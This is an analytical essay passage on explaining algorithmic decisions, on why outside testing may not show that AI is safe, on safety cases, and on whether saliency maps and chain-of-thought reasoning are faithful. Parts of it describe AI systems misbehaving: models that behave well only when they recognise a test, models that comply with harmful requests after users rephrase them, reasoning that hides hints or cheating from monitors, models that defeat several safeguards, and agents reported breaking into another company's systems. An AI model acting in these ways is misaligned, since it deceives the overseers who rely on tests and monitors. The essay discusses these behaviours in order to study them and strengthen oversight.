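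Kim and Routledge illustrate the first kind with the Apple Card, a credit card that Apple launched with the bank Goldman Sachs in August 2019. David Hansson received a credit limit twenty times higher than his wife Jamie's, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the better credit score. A customer service representative blamed the algorithm, and Goldman Sachs said it did not base decisions on factors like gender. Kim and Routledge think the company owed her an explanation of how the system worked and which features produced her result.

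Customers have good reason to want explanations, but the argument from trust has two weaknesses. An independent inspection or a promise of compensation might also give customers grounds for trust, so explanation is probably not the only way to provide them. The argument also works best for people who had a real choice about sharing their data. A disabled woman who must fill in a form to get money for rent has not meaningfully consented. Her claim to an explanation should be no weaker than a credit card customer's, and on Vredenburgh's account it is stronger because she cannot go elsewhere.

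Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *What we informationally owe each other*, add that people have a claim to understand important events in their lives, even when they cannot use the information to change anything. They compare withholding information to a lie told out of kindness, which can be an affront to someone even if it doesn't change what she does. This might explain why a dismissed teacher could still want to know the reason after finding a better job, a wish that compensation and appeals do not satisfy. But the claim is hard to limit, because people would like to understand far more than others can reasonably be made to tell them. Rubel and colleagues accept that other considerations can outweigh it.

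### Whether there is a right at all

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that people have no right to an explanation in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. They consider a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, a right based on public reason (roughly, the idea that political power must be justified by reasons all citizens could accept), and a right to a higher-level explanation of an entire automated system. They argue that these rights are unnecessary, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to secure the benefits people want from them.

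All three complaints could apply to the refused benefit. An explanation would be superfluous if the law already required the agency to give reasons. It would be impossible if the agency used a network nobody could interpret. It would be second best if spending the same money on testing prevented more wrongful refusals.

The first two complaints do not seem decisive. Even if other laws already require reasons, people may still want to know what justifies those laws, and Vredenburgh offers her argument partly as a moral basis for them. As for impossibility, the agency did not have to use the uninterpretable network. She holds that when a system distributes serious harms or things people are entitled to, the right to explanation rules out opaque procedures that give people no chance to learn how to comply with the rules. The agency would have to use a simpler model or a person instead.

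The third complaint is more serious. Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support anything as weighty as a right. Rarity alone does not show this. Suppose that one refusal in fifty is wrong and that only the claimant, once told the reasons, would notice. The agency does not know which refusal is wrong, so it has to explain all fifty. Defendants have a right to hear the evidence against them for a similar reason, although most of them could not refute it. If the proportion were one in a million, the agency would do better to spend the money elsewhere. The dispute therefore depends largely on how often explanations reveal mistakes that other safeguards miss, which philosophical argument cannot establish.

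Karlan and Kugelberg also object that advocates demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar decisions in science policy. For example, a government may use a complicated model to limit a chemical in drinking water without explaining the model to each resident. One possible response is to defend the difference. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) do this in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, where they argue that some situations call for higher standards of transparency from algorithms than from people. Vredenburgh doesn't need to do so, because the right she defends applies equally to a bureaucracy without computers. She could also say that a limit on a chemical is a general rule, on which residents can comment before it takes effect, while a refusal depends on facts about one person, who is often best placed to correct them.

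### Explanations that make decisions worse

Requiring an explanation may have a serious drawback if it changes how people decide, even when the explanation takes no effort to write. Cordasco and Véliz make this argument in the *Journal of Business Ethics* (2026). An explanation helps people advocate for themselves only if it is reliable, meaning it tracks the truth, and verifiable, meaning someone independent can check it. They argue that both requirements conflict with accuracy in open-ended decisions, where the decision-maker has to discover the right criteria while deciding.

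A theatre board choosing an artistic director may have no complete list of what it wants, and may realise only after meeting one candidate that she has a quality it had not thought to look for. If the board had to give every rejected candidate an explanation that an outsider could verify, it would be tempted to rely on things that are easy to check, such as years of experience, and would probably choose worse. Cordasco and Véliz find a similar trade-off in AI systems. They conclude that the interest in self-advocacy cannot by itself support a general right to what they call thick explanation, and that where people are owed one, the reason has to be legality, fairness or trust.

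This is a problem for Vredenburgh's proposal that institutions decide with a complex model and explain with a simple one. If the simple model is inaccurate, people will plan and appeal using false information. She accepts that some systems may allow only abstract and somewhat inaccurate explanations, and that such explanations can create an illusion of understanding. Restricting institutions to rules they can state accurately would solve that problem, but might lead to more bad decisions.

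The argument has less force where the criteria are fixed in advance. A disability benefit is meant to go to people who meet conditions set by law, and an official who adds conditions while reading a file is breaking the law. Good teaching is harder to define, so IMPACT may be a less favourable example for Vredenburgh than it first appears. But a school that dismisses teachers for failing a standard it cannot state gives them no fair chance to meet it. Vredenburgh already allows explanations to be more abstract when people compete for benefits than when an institution imposes harms or withholds entitlements. She may therefore disagree with Cordasco and Véliz less about particular cases than about whether self-advocacy is enough to justify a duty to explain.

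How much accuracy is at stake also matters. Grant and colleagues cite recent studies suggesting that the gap between opaque and interpretable models may be insignificant in many settings. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) suggests avoiding the trade-off by changing the role of the system. An opaque model may then support even high-risk decisions, as long as someone can explain the decision and the model does not largely replace the decision-maker, leaving people only to check its outputs. This would help when the model only directs an official's attention to part of a file, but it would not completely answer Cordasco and Véliz, because they find the same conflict in decisions made entirely by people.

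### Due consideration

Grant and colleagues also object to opaque systems, but they doubt that these systems are usually wrong because they breach a duty to disclose information. Employers in the United States have no general legal duty to explain the logic of their hiring decisions. Doctors often cannot explain how their diagnostic methods work, and they do not seem to wrong their patients as a result. A judge who decides on bail by flipping a coin wrongs the defendant even if she tells him about the coin, because she has not given him due consideration. Due consideration requires decision-makers to use procedures that respond appropriately to people's moral claims.

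A natural objection is that the most accurate procedure gives people the most consideration, even if it is opaque. Grant and colleagues concede that accuracy matters, but they give several reasons why an opaque model may still fall short. It may perform worse in use than in testing. One model for screening job applications learned to favour people named Jared, presumably because of a single star employee. An opaque model may also use evidence that decision-makers should ignore, such as an applicant's race, which a model can sometimes infer from other data.

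Their best example concerns evidence that a model leaves out. A defendant with a long criminal record receives a high score from COMPAS, an American program for predicting reoffending, which they assume for the sake of argument is very accurate on average. His neurologist testifies that a brain tumour caused his crimes and that surgeons have removed it. COMPAS doesn't use such evidence, and a judge who followed the score and ignored the neurologist would plainly treat him unfairly. To avoid that mistake, the judge needs to know only that COMPAS leaves out neurological evidence, not how it calculates its scores. The judge could probably learn this from a list of inputs, though such a list would not be enough to discover the rule about Aloysius.

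The argument improves on Vredenburgh's in one respect, because the duty does not depend on whether the defendant asks questions or could understand the answers. But explanation is still useful, because if the coin-flipping judge hides the coin, the defendant has little chance of finding out that she wronged him, and she will treat the next defendant the same way.

### Appeal, audit and compensation

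On Vredenburgh's account, whether people have a right to explanation depends on whether other safeguards would serve them better. She discusses Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer rejected him after a personality test. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about eighteen months earlier, and his father, a retired lawyer, complained of discrimination to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. No employer had explained its decision to Behm, so learning his score seems to have been enough for the complaint.

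Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position would not have complained, because they would not have had a lawyer for a father. Someone who learns that she lost a job because of her credit score may not know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, let alone that it is a doubtful one. That is true, but Behm's case supports free legal help at least as strongly as explanation. He had a lawyer and complained without an explanation, and he might well not have complained if he had been given an explanation but had no lawyer.

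Audits can find problems that no applicant could see. American regulators treat a hiring procedure as suspect if a protected group's selection rate is 80 per cent or less of that of the most successful group. An employer who hired 50 of every 100 applicants from one group and 35 of every 100 from another would have to justify the procedure, because the second group's rate is only 70 per cent of the first's. Vredenburgh approves of this arrangement, in which evidence of unfairness triggers the duty to explain. It is probably a better way to detect discrimination than giving each rejected applicant a letter of explanation. But the benefits agency could get excellent results in an audit of error rates without anyone discovering that it had counted one woman's sister's wages as hers.

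A full rehearing could correct that mistake without any explanation, but an agency that automatically reheard every refusal would do much of its work twice. Vredenburgh points out that where people have to request an appeal, appeals are of little use to those who do not know whether they have grounds for one.

Without an explanation, people sometimes can't even prepare a case. Rubel and colleagues describe Carmen Arroyo, whose son Mikhail had an accident in July 2015 that left him unable to speak, walk or look after himself. She wanted him to live with her, and the manager of her apartment complex checked his background with CrimSAFE, a CoreLogic product. The report indicated a disqualifying criminal record without giving the charge, date or outcome. Mikhail had never been convicted of a crime, but the manager refused him. Arroyo would have achieved little by appealing to the manager, because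 neither of them knew what she had to disprove.

Catherine Taylor of Arkansas, by contrast, knew why the Red Cross had rejected her for a job. A background check had attributed to her a drug charge that belonged to a woman of the same name in Illinois. The company that had supplied the report said it could not change its sources, and Taylor found at least ten other companies with inaccurate reports about her. The explanation was of limited use to her because nobody had to act on it.

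Compensation would have helped both families with their losses, but somebody first has to discover the mistake. An audit can find a fault that affects many people, and an agency could then pay them all without waiting for claims. When the mistake is in one file, the person concerned is often the only one who knows the true facts and has a reason to check. An agency that imposes penalties or refuses entitlements therefore ought to tell her which facts and rule it relied on, unless it is willing to rehear every case. The agency has to know the facts and rule itself before it can tell her, and it may not know them if it simply adopts a neural network's output.

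None of these safeguards solves the problem with GOV-1. The student can appeal, the auditors can find no bias, and the government can compensate her for any error, but she still will not know how to prepare. For this purpose there is no good substitute for telling people in advance what counts. If an organisation cannot specify that, as may be true of the theatre board, it can at least say so. Vredenburgh adds that when few paths lead to something people badly want, it may be better to create more paths than to give everyone detailed advice about the existing ones.

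## Why outside testing may not be enough for safety

A hospital that wrongly sends a patient home may have no chance to correct the mistake, whereas an agency that wrongly refuses a benefit can pay the arrears later. The hospital therefore needs evidence beforehand that the software advising it is safe. The usual way to get this evidence is to run the system on many test cases and count the failures, which testers can do without knowing anything about how the system works. If the results were good enough evidence of safety, the safety argument for transparency would fail, because assessors would not need that knowledge.

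### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails in a proportion p of its uses, and testers draw their cases at random from those uses. The system passes one test with probability 1 − p, and it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After n tests without a failure, the testers can ask how high p could be before such a clean record would be a surprise. If they count anything with a probability below 5 per cent as a surprise, the highest plausible value of p satisfies

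(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and they call 3/n a 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate.

Ten thousand tests without a failure therefore give an upper bound of 3 in 10,000, or 300 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be much lower, even zero. But a system that failed 300 times in a million would have about one chance in 20 of passing all 10,000 tests, and a system that failed 100 times in a million would pass them all more than a third of the time. To bring the bound down to one in a million, testers need about three million tests without a failure. If one test fails, they need about 4.7 million in total.

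Whether outside testing is enough depends on how the system is used. A benefits agency that wants to know whether its software gets fewer than one claim in 100 wrong needs only about 300 tests without an error, although a caseworker has to work out the right answer to each. Far more tests are needed when even rare failures are serious. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself with software tools, might do great damage with one bad action in a million. Checking for failures that rare would take about three million tests, or more than 340 years of running time if each test took an hour. A developer could finish in about four months by running a thousand tests at once, but it would have to start again whenever it changed the model substantially.

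Engineers who understand what they are building can avoid much of this testing. A structural engineer can judge whether a design is safe without building three million bridges, because the engineer knows which properties of the site and materials matter and can calculate how the bridge will behave under loads that no one has tried. People testing an opaque system know only how it behaved in the cases they chose.

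### When tests and real use differ

The 3/n rule is reliable only if the tests resemble real use and the system behaves the same way in both. There is reason to doubt both assumptions with current models.

In November 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a paper arguing that single-prompt tests may not reveal how models behave in practice, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A model may refuse a harmful request and then comply after the user rephrases it several times or gradually changes the context. Ten thousand single-prompt tests would reveal very little about that kind of failure. The problem is worse for agents, because an agent that writes code, uses other programs and remembers earlier steps can get into far more situations than any list of questions covers. The tests may also not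 be fully independent. If testers produce 10,000 cases by rewording 100 situations, and the model treats every version of a situation alike, they have effectively run about 100 tests, and the bound on the failure rate is 3 in 100.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to track evaluation awareness and set blocking thresholds for it. Suppose a model recognised four tests in five and behaved well in those only because it had recognised them. Of 10,000 tests passed without a failure, only 2,000 would then be informative, and the upper bound on its failure rate would rise from 300 in a million to 1,500 in a million. The true rate could be worse still, because the most important tests, such as a staged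 opportunity to steal data, may also be the easiest to recognise, and running more tests of the same kind would not help.

Developers can avoid both problems by monitoring how the model handles genuine cases in real use, but then they get the evidence only after people have been exposed to the risk.

### Asthma and the pneumonia model

A system can also pass every test and still be dangerous because it is right for the wrong reason. Caruana (2017), a machine-learning researcher at Microsoft, illustrates this danger with a pneumonia project that he and his colleagues wrote up in 2015. The researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. They trained several kinds of model on past patients' records. Neural networks were the most accurate. A less accurate method produced rules that people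 could read, one of which linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of dying.

The pattern was real. Doctors considered asthmatics with pneumonia to be at very high risk and treated them aggressively, often in intensive care. Asthmatics also tended to go to hospital sooner. As a result, they died less often than other patients. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an account of the same project, points out that asthmatics are at lower risk only if doctors treat them quickly and aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent asthmatics home without the treatment that had lowered their risk.

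Ordinary testing would not have caught this error. The asthmatics in the test records had also received intensive care, so a prediction of low risk would have counted as correct. Data from other hospitals might have exposed the X-ray detector's reliance on metal tokens, but it would not have helped here if doctors there also rushed asthmatics into intensive care. Testers would have needed data from asthmatics who had not received that care, and Caruana notes that collecting it would be unethical.

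The researchers noticed the problem because they could read the rule. Caruana reasoned that if the rule-based method had learned it, the neural network probably had too. He also worried that the network might have learned other bad patterns that the rule-based method had missed. The researchers judged the neural network too risky for real patients and used logistic regression, a simpler statistical method, instead.

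The researchers could have found this fault without looking inside the neural network, by entering the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without, and comparing the predictions. This outside test takes seconds, but somebody first has to suspect asthma among all the other facts in a medical record, and the researchers got that idea from the readable rule. They also needed medical knowledge to see that the rule was dangerous, because a programmer might have accepted it as an interesting discovery.

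### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London thinks it would be a mistake to demand explanations from medical AI. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century and are still not sure why it works. London contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where experts know the causes well enough to justify a design from theory. He cites Aristotle's remark that people with experience and no theory often get better results than people who know only the theory. In medicine, he argues, a careful trial usually deserves more confidence than an explanation.

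Relying on explanations has also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that the theory was false. Researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped the trial early because more of them were getting cancer and dying than in the comparison group. About half of the drugs that reach the last stage of trials fail, although each had a plausible theory behind it. London adds that doctors' judgements are often opaque too, because they rest on associations that doctors have learned over years and cannot fully state. If a hospital chooses a less accurate model because people can understand how it works, some patients will go undiagnosed whom a more accurate model would have identified.

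London reads the asthma case differently from Caruana. The model was correct about the risk patients faced under the care they normally received, and a hospital could have used it to find patients who needed additional care. The mistake would have been to use it to decide who could safely do without hospital care. A readable model may even encourage such mistakes, because people take its associations for causes. London wants regulators to limit each system to the tasks for which tests have confirmed its accuracy. Developers would have to test it on several sets of data, look for conditions in which it fails, and compare it with existing care in trials on new patients. Hospitals would keep auditing it after adopting it.

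This is a strong case against requiring everyone to understand a model's internal workings, but testing still requires background knowledge. No one could tell that the pneumonia data were unsuited to the question about admission without knowing how hospitals had treated the patients. London's proposal therefore depends on transparency about the data and the purpose of the system, even if the model itself remains opaque.

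Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, replies that medicine has three features that government and corporate uses of AI often lack. Doctors can measure whether a treatment works, patients in a good health system have reason to trust their doctors without checking every decision, and doctor and patient usually want the same thing. Lazar gives bail as a counterexample. If a judge detains a defendant because a program predicts he would be rearrested, nobody finds out whether he would have been, and Lazar thinks randomised trials are inconceivable in such a case.

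Lazar overstates how hard measurement is. Courts could choose at random which judges see the program's scores, then compare rearrests and detentions between the two groups. This would not show what any one defendant would have done, but a drug trial doesn't show how a particular patient would have fared without the drug either. Lazar's points about trust and interests seem stronger. The defendant wants to go home, the company wants to sell its program, and the judge may want above all to avoid releasing someone who goes on to commit a notorious crime.

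Lazar also argues that people who do not know how a decision about them is made must assume a substantial probability that it is unreliable, so they remain at risk even when it turns out well. A long test record should lower that probability even without an explanation of how the system works, as it does for lithium. The record helps much less when the system is used in conditions that the tests did not cover.

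The comparison with drugs is weaker still for the most capable AI models. Unlike a pill, a model may be able to detect that it is being tested. Testing can also miss rare harms. If 1,500 people take a new painkiller in a trial and none has a bad reaction, the true rate could still be one in 500. Medicine can tolerate this partly because a bad reaction harms one patient, and doctors can stop prescribing the drug when reports come in. A fault in an AI model may affect thousands of organisations at once. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of the medical debate, makes a distinction that partly reflects this difference. It finds a compelling case against opaque algorithms that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI system that lacks an explanation.

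### What auditors can learn with more access

How much an outside assessor can discover depends on what the developer lets her see. With black-box access, she can only enter inputs of her choice and read the outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least this much access, because it provides evidence about the actual system instead of someone's description of it. The same methods work however the system is built, and the auditor can repeat a question as often as she wants. The paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. That claim is reasonable for a credit model that always gives the same file the same score, but too strong for a model that may recognise the audit and behave differently during it.

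Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need more than black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* allows for this. It asks in which contexts auditors need stronger access and notes that such access also brings more risk. For example, a company that shares its model's parameters risks having them leaked.

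| What the auditor can see | What she can do with it | What may still escape her |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Measure error rates and compare cases that differ in one detail | Faults nobody thought to test for, and good behaviour that depends on recognising the test |
| Probabilities of possible outputs | See how close the model came to a different answer | Harmful answers in a form she did not look for |
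| The model's parameters | Search systematically for inputs that cause failures, retrain the model, study its internal workings | Faults that her search or her methods of interpretation miss |
| Records of training and use | Check where the data came from, what earlier tests found and what the developer left out | Anything the developer never recorded |

Some of these forms of access avoid the limit set by the 3/n rule. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word. If a dangerous answer to a particular question has a probability of one in a million, an auditor who sees only the outputs would have to ask the question about three million times to have a good chance of seeing it. An auditor who can see the probabilities can calculate that figure directly. With the parameters, she can also search for the worst case by working out which small changes to an input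 push the model towards a failure, and following them. If she finds no failure, one may still exist, and there is no simple formula for how reassuring her result is. Retraining a model on a few examples can reveal abilities that its safety training had hidden. Researchers can also try to infer a model's aims from its internal workings, though the accuracy of these inferences has to be tested separately.

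Developers have mostly let outsiders test how their systems behave. In a statement for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI describes how red teamers, people who deliberately try to make a system misbehave, worked with versions of GPT-4o from different stages of training for several months before release. OpenAI also worked with the British and American AI safety institutes and with two independent organisations, METR and Apollo. Apollo tested the later o1 model for scheming, or covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend, and METR tested how well it carried out tasks on its own. Access to several versions is better than access to the finished product alone, because assessors can see when a behaviour appeared and whether a safeguard removed it. But it does not let them check whether a model that passed a test had detected that it was being tested.

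### What a safety case has to show

In aviation and nuclear power, a company has to make a safety case to the regulator, explaining what its test results mean. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed that developers of the most capable AI models make safety cases too, either voluntarily or because governments require them. Ten thousand clean tests of a model would be one piece of evidence in such a case. The developer would also have to justify the assumptions behind the 3/n rule, that the tests resemble the intended use and that the model behaves the same way in both.

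OpenAI partly adopted the idea on 28 September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company wants developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour. It calls full safety cases an aspiration and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation, because models become complex in new ways at each level of capability. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the use of the finished model.

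*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes a procedure for documenting and reviewing the safety of a training run. The documentation must cover how the developer discourages bad behaviour during training, contains the model and monitors what it does. Another member of the team looks for flaws in the safety argument and writes a dissenting report, which the people in charge of the training run have to answer. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the document's claims. If someone discovers a new problem that might invalidate the safety argument, such as a security flaw, the company must be ready to pause every run that depends on that argument.

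Much of this requires the company to be transparent but does not require anyone to understand the model. An argument that a model is safe because it is contained can succeed even if the model is completely opaque. Engineers design the sandbox, the closed computing environment in which a model trains, so they can inspect it and explain why it should hold. But after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concluded that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone. OpenAI now combines it with monitoring and other safeguards, so that one can catch what another misses.

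Combining safeguards can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose three safeguards each miss one dangerous action in 100. If they fail independently, all three will miss the same action about once in a million times, and testers could support the one-in-100 rate for each safeguard with roughly 300 tests without a miss, instead of running three million on the whole system. But if the model has learned a trick that defeats all three, and uses it in one dangerous action in 1,000, the combined failure rate is at least one in 1,000, and 300 tests will probably not include the trick. To show that the safeguards fail independently, the developer needs some account of what the model might do to get past them, which counting failures will not provide.

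OpenAI's answer relies partly on a form of transparency. It evaluates how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer. A model is easier to catch cheating if it writes down that it intends to. The September guidelines keep the automated graders used in training from seeing the reasoning, because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning might learn to write it and cheat anyway. A safety case that depends on monitoring must also establish how far the written reasoning reports what actually produced an answer.

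InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, says that by December 2026 OpenAI wanted all developers to prove that their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to cross a set level of capability. OpenAI proposed that the criteria for the first level focus on whether people can monitor the model, because it had found that monitoring becomes harder as capabilities grow. To decide when a model reaches a level, it favoured perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, together with other evaluations. The perplexity figures that OpenAI published came from its internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them. A regulator that relied on those figures would have to trust OpenAI about when it had to prove that its safeguards were adequate.

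## Laboratory tests of whether explanations are true to the model

Vredenburgh would let an institution make decisions with a neural network and explain them with a simpler model. OpenAI's monitors rely on the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. In either case, a false explanation could lead an assessor to approve a dangerous system, or make an official more confident in defending a wrong refusal.

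Researchers test whether an explanation is faithful by changing one factor in the input and running the system again. If the output changes, the factor mattered, and a faithful explanation should have mentioned it. The benefits agency could run the woman's claim once with her sister's wages in the file and once without. If removing the wages turned the refusal into an award, but the refusal letter cited only a missing document, the letter was unfaithful.

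This test is better at exposing false explanations than at confirming true ones. Testers can change only the factors they think of. They may also miss a factor that did matter. If the wages and the missing document would each have led to a refusal, removing only the wages does not change the decision. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites Parcalabescu and Frank's objection that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not how the model works inside.

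### Pictures of what a model looked at

Many early explanations of neural networks were saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to the output. A radiologist might use one to check whether a pneumonia detector had responded to the lungs or to a metal token. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether these maps depend on the model at all.

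The simplest maps use a gradient. If S(x) is the model's score for "bird" and x is the list of pixel values, the gradient ∂S/∂x shows how much a slight change in each pixel would change the score. For the simple model S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so a model with different weights gets a different explanation. More elaborate methods modify the gradient to produce a cleaner picture.

Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrew the maps. A network with random parameters has learned nothing about birds, so a faithful map should change a lot. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it fitted more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

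Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. Their maps hardly changed even when every parameter was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture and needs no training. Methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel values gave mixed results. The numbers changed, but people could still make out the bird because the image dominated the product. Someone judging by eye could have accepted a map of a network with random parameters as a sensible explanation.

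*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that whether a method passes the first test depends on the images and the task. On pictures built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label, both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed. A method that fails on one set of images may therefore work on another. Passing is also weak evidence, because it shows that a map depends on the model but not that it highlights the right things. Usually nobody knows what the correct map would look like.

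### Explaining a complex model or using a simpler one

Rudin (2018) goes further in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, arguing that institutions should stop relying on post-hoc explanations when the stakes are high. She says such explanations "must be wrong" in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it in making decisions. An explanation that matches the model in 90 per cent of cases is wrong about one person in ten.

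An explanation can closely match a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model reached them. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, with a simple model that used race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may have used age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, and that a model using race could make similar predictions for different reasons. The same problem affects Vredenburgh's suggestion that engineers check a simple model by comparing its outputs with the network's on new cases. Agreement would show that the simple model predicts the network's decisions, but the network might still have made them for other reasons.

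Rudin wants institutions to use models that people can read in the first place. She calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, particularly for data in tables with meaningful columns, such as age or income. COMPAS uses more than 130 inputs, but three rules about age and past crimes predicted reoffending equally well. Long forms are also more likely to contain errors. If staff mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on the same data. Her team gained more by reading the models, noticing faults in the data and correcting them.

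*Improving Explanations* (2026) still describes the trade-off between readability and accuracy as contentious, but the disagreement now depends largely on the kind of data. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) accepts that readable models can compete with opaque ones on tables, and contrasts this with images and language. The loss of accuracy can also vary within a single task. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) compared readable rules with XGBoost, a complex model, on 21,574 donated kidneys. The rules were essentially as accurate as XGBoost where they were most certain, and most of their additional errors came from less certain cases. They also left some kidneys undecided, and the study suggests that a complex model may judge some of those better.

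Post-hoc methods remain popular because they work with any model and don't reduce its accuracy, although *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) notes many negative results about them. Benefits agencies and banks mostly base decisions on tabular data, so Rudin's argument is strong in the cases where people have the best claim to be given reasons. An agency that prefers an opaque model should at least have tried a readable one on the same data, though a readable model can also mislead, as the asthma rule did.

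### Whether a model's written reasoning is true

Rudin's remedy helps much less with language models, but these models seem to explain themselves when they write out a chain of thought. Since at least 2023, researchers have tested whether this text is true to the model. Turpin and colleagues added cues to questions, such as an answer supposedly suggested by an expert, and found that models followed the cues but gave other reasons for their answers. Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or added mistakes to it. Models could still reach the right answer, which suggests that the written reasoning had not always determined it.

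Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested two reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. It added hints to multiple-choice questions and checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hints that influenced the answers. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so detail is not a sign of truth. When reinforcement learning led a model to exploit the hints, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

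Young ran a similar experiment on 12 models whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint. He then added a hint that pointed to a wrong answer and asked again, counting the hint as an influence only if the model switched to that answer. The models switched in 10,276 of the 29,880 runs with a written hint. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning in those runs had relied on the hint. The share judged to have done so ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size hardly predicted it.

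DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, nearly twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge counted more responses as mentioning them, and that the company serving the model may have updated it. With a second judging method, which searched the reasoning for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three language models, the overall rate rose from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent.

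| What the hint claimed | Faithful according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Faithful according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question give this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

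The professor hint has the second-lowest rate in one column and the highest in the other. The reasoning probably often mentioned the professor but argued for the answer on other grounds, which a keyword search would count as faithful and a judge checking for reliance on the hint would not. A regulator that required, say, 90 per cent faithfulness would therefore also have to specify the hints and the judge.

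Users may learn far less than a monitor reading the chain of thought. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, a model OpenAI released for public download, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. If a company shows customers only the answer, the explanation they get may omit the decisive factor even though it appears in the company's own records.

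Models can also reason unfaithfully without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for such reasoning in responses to ordinary questions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two questions that should have opposite answers, and justifies each with a different argument. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

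### Why readable reasoning may still help

A chain of thought can reveal a plan to cheat even if it is incomplete. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) therefore defend monitoring it for signs of misbehaviour. The group includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the British AI Security Institute. A model's monitorability is how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the model's reasoning, and it can be high even where faithfulness is imperfect.

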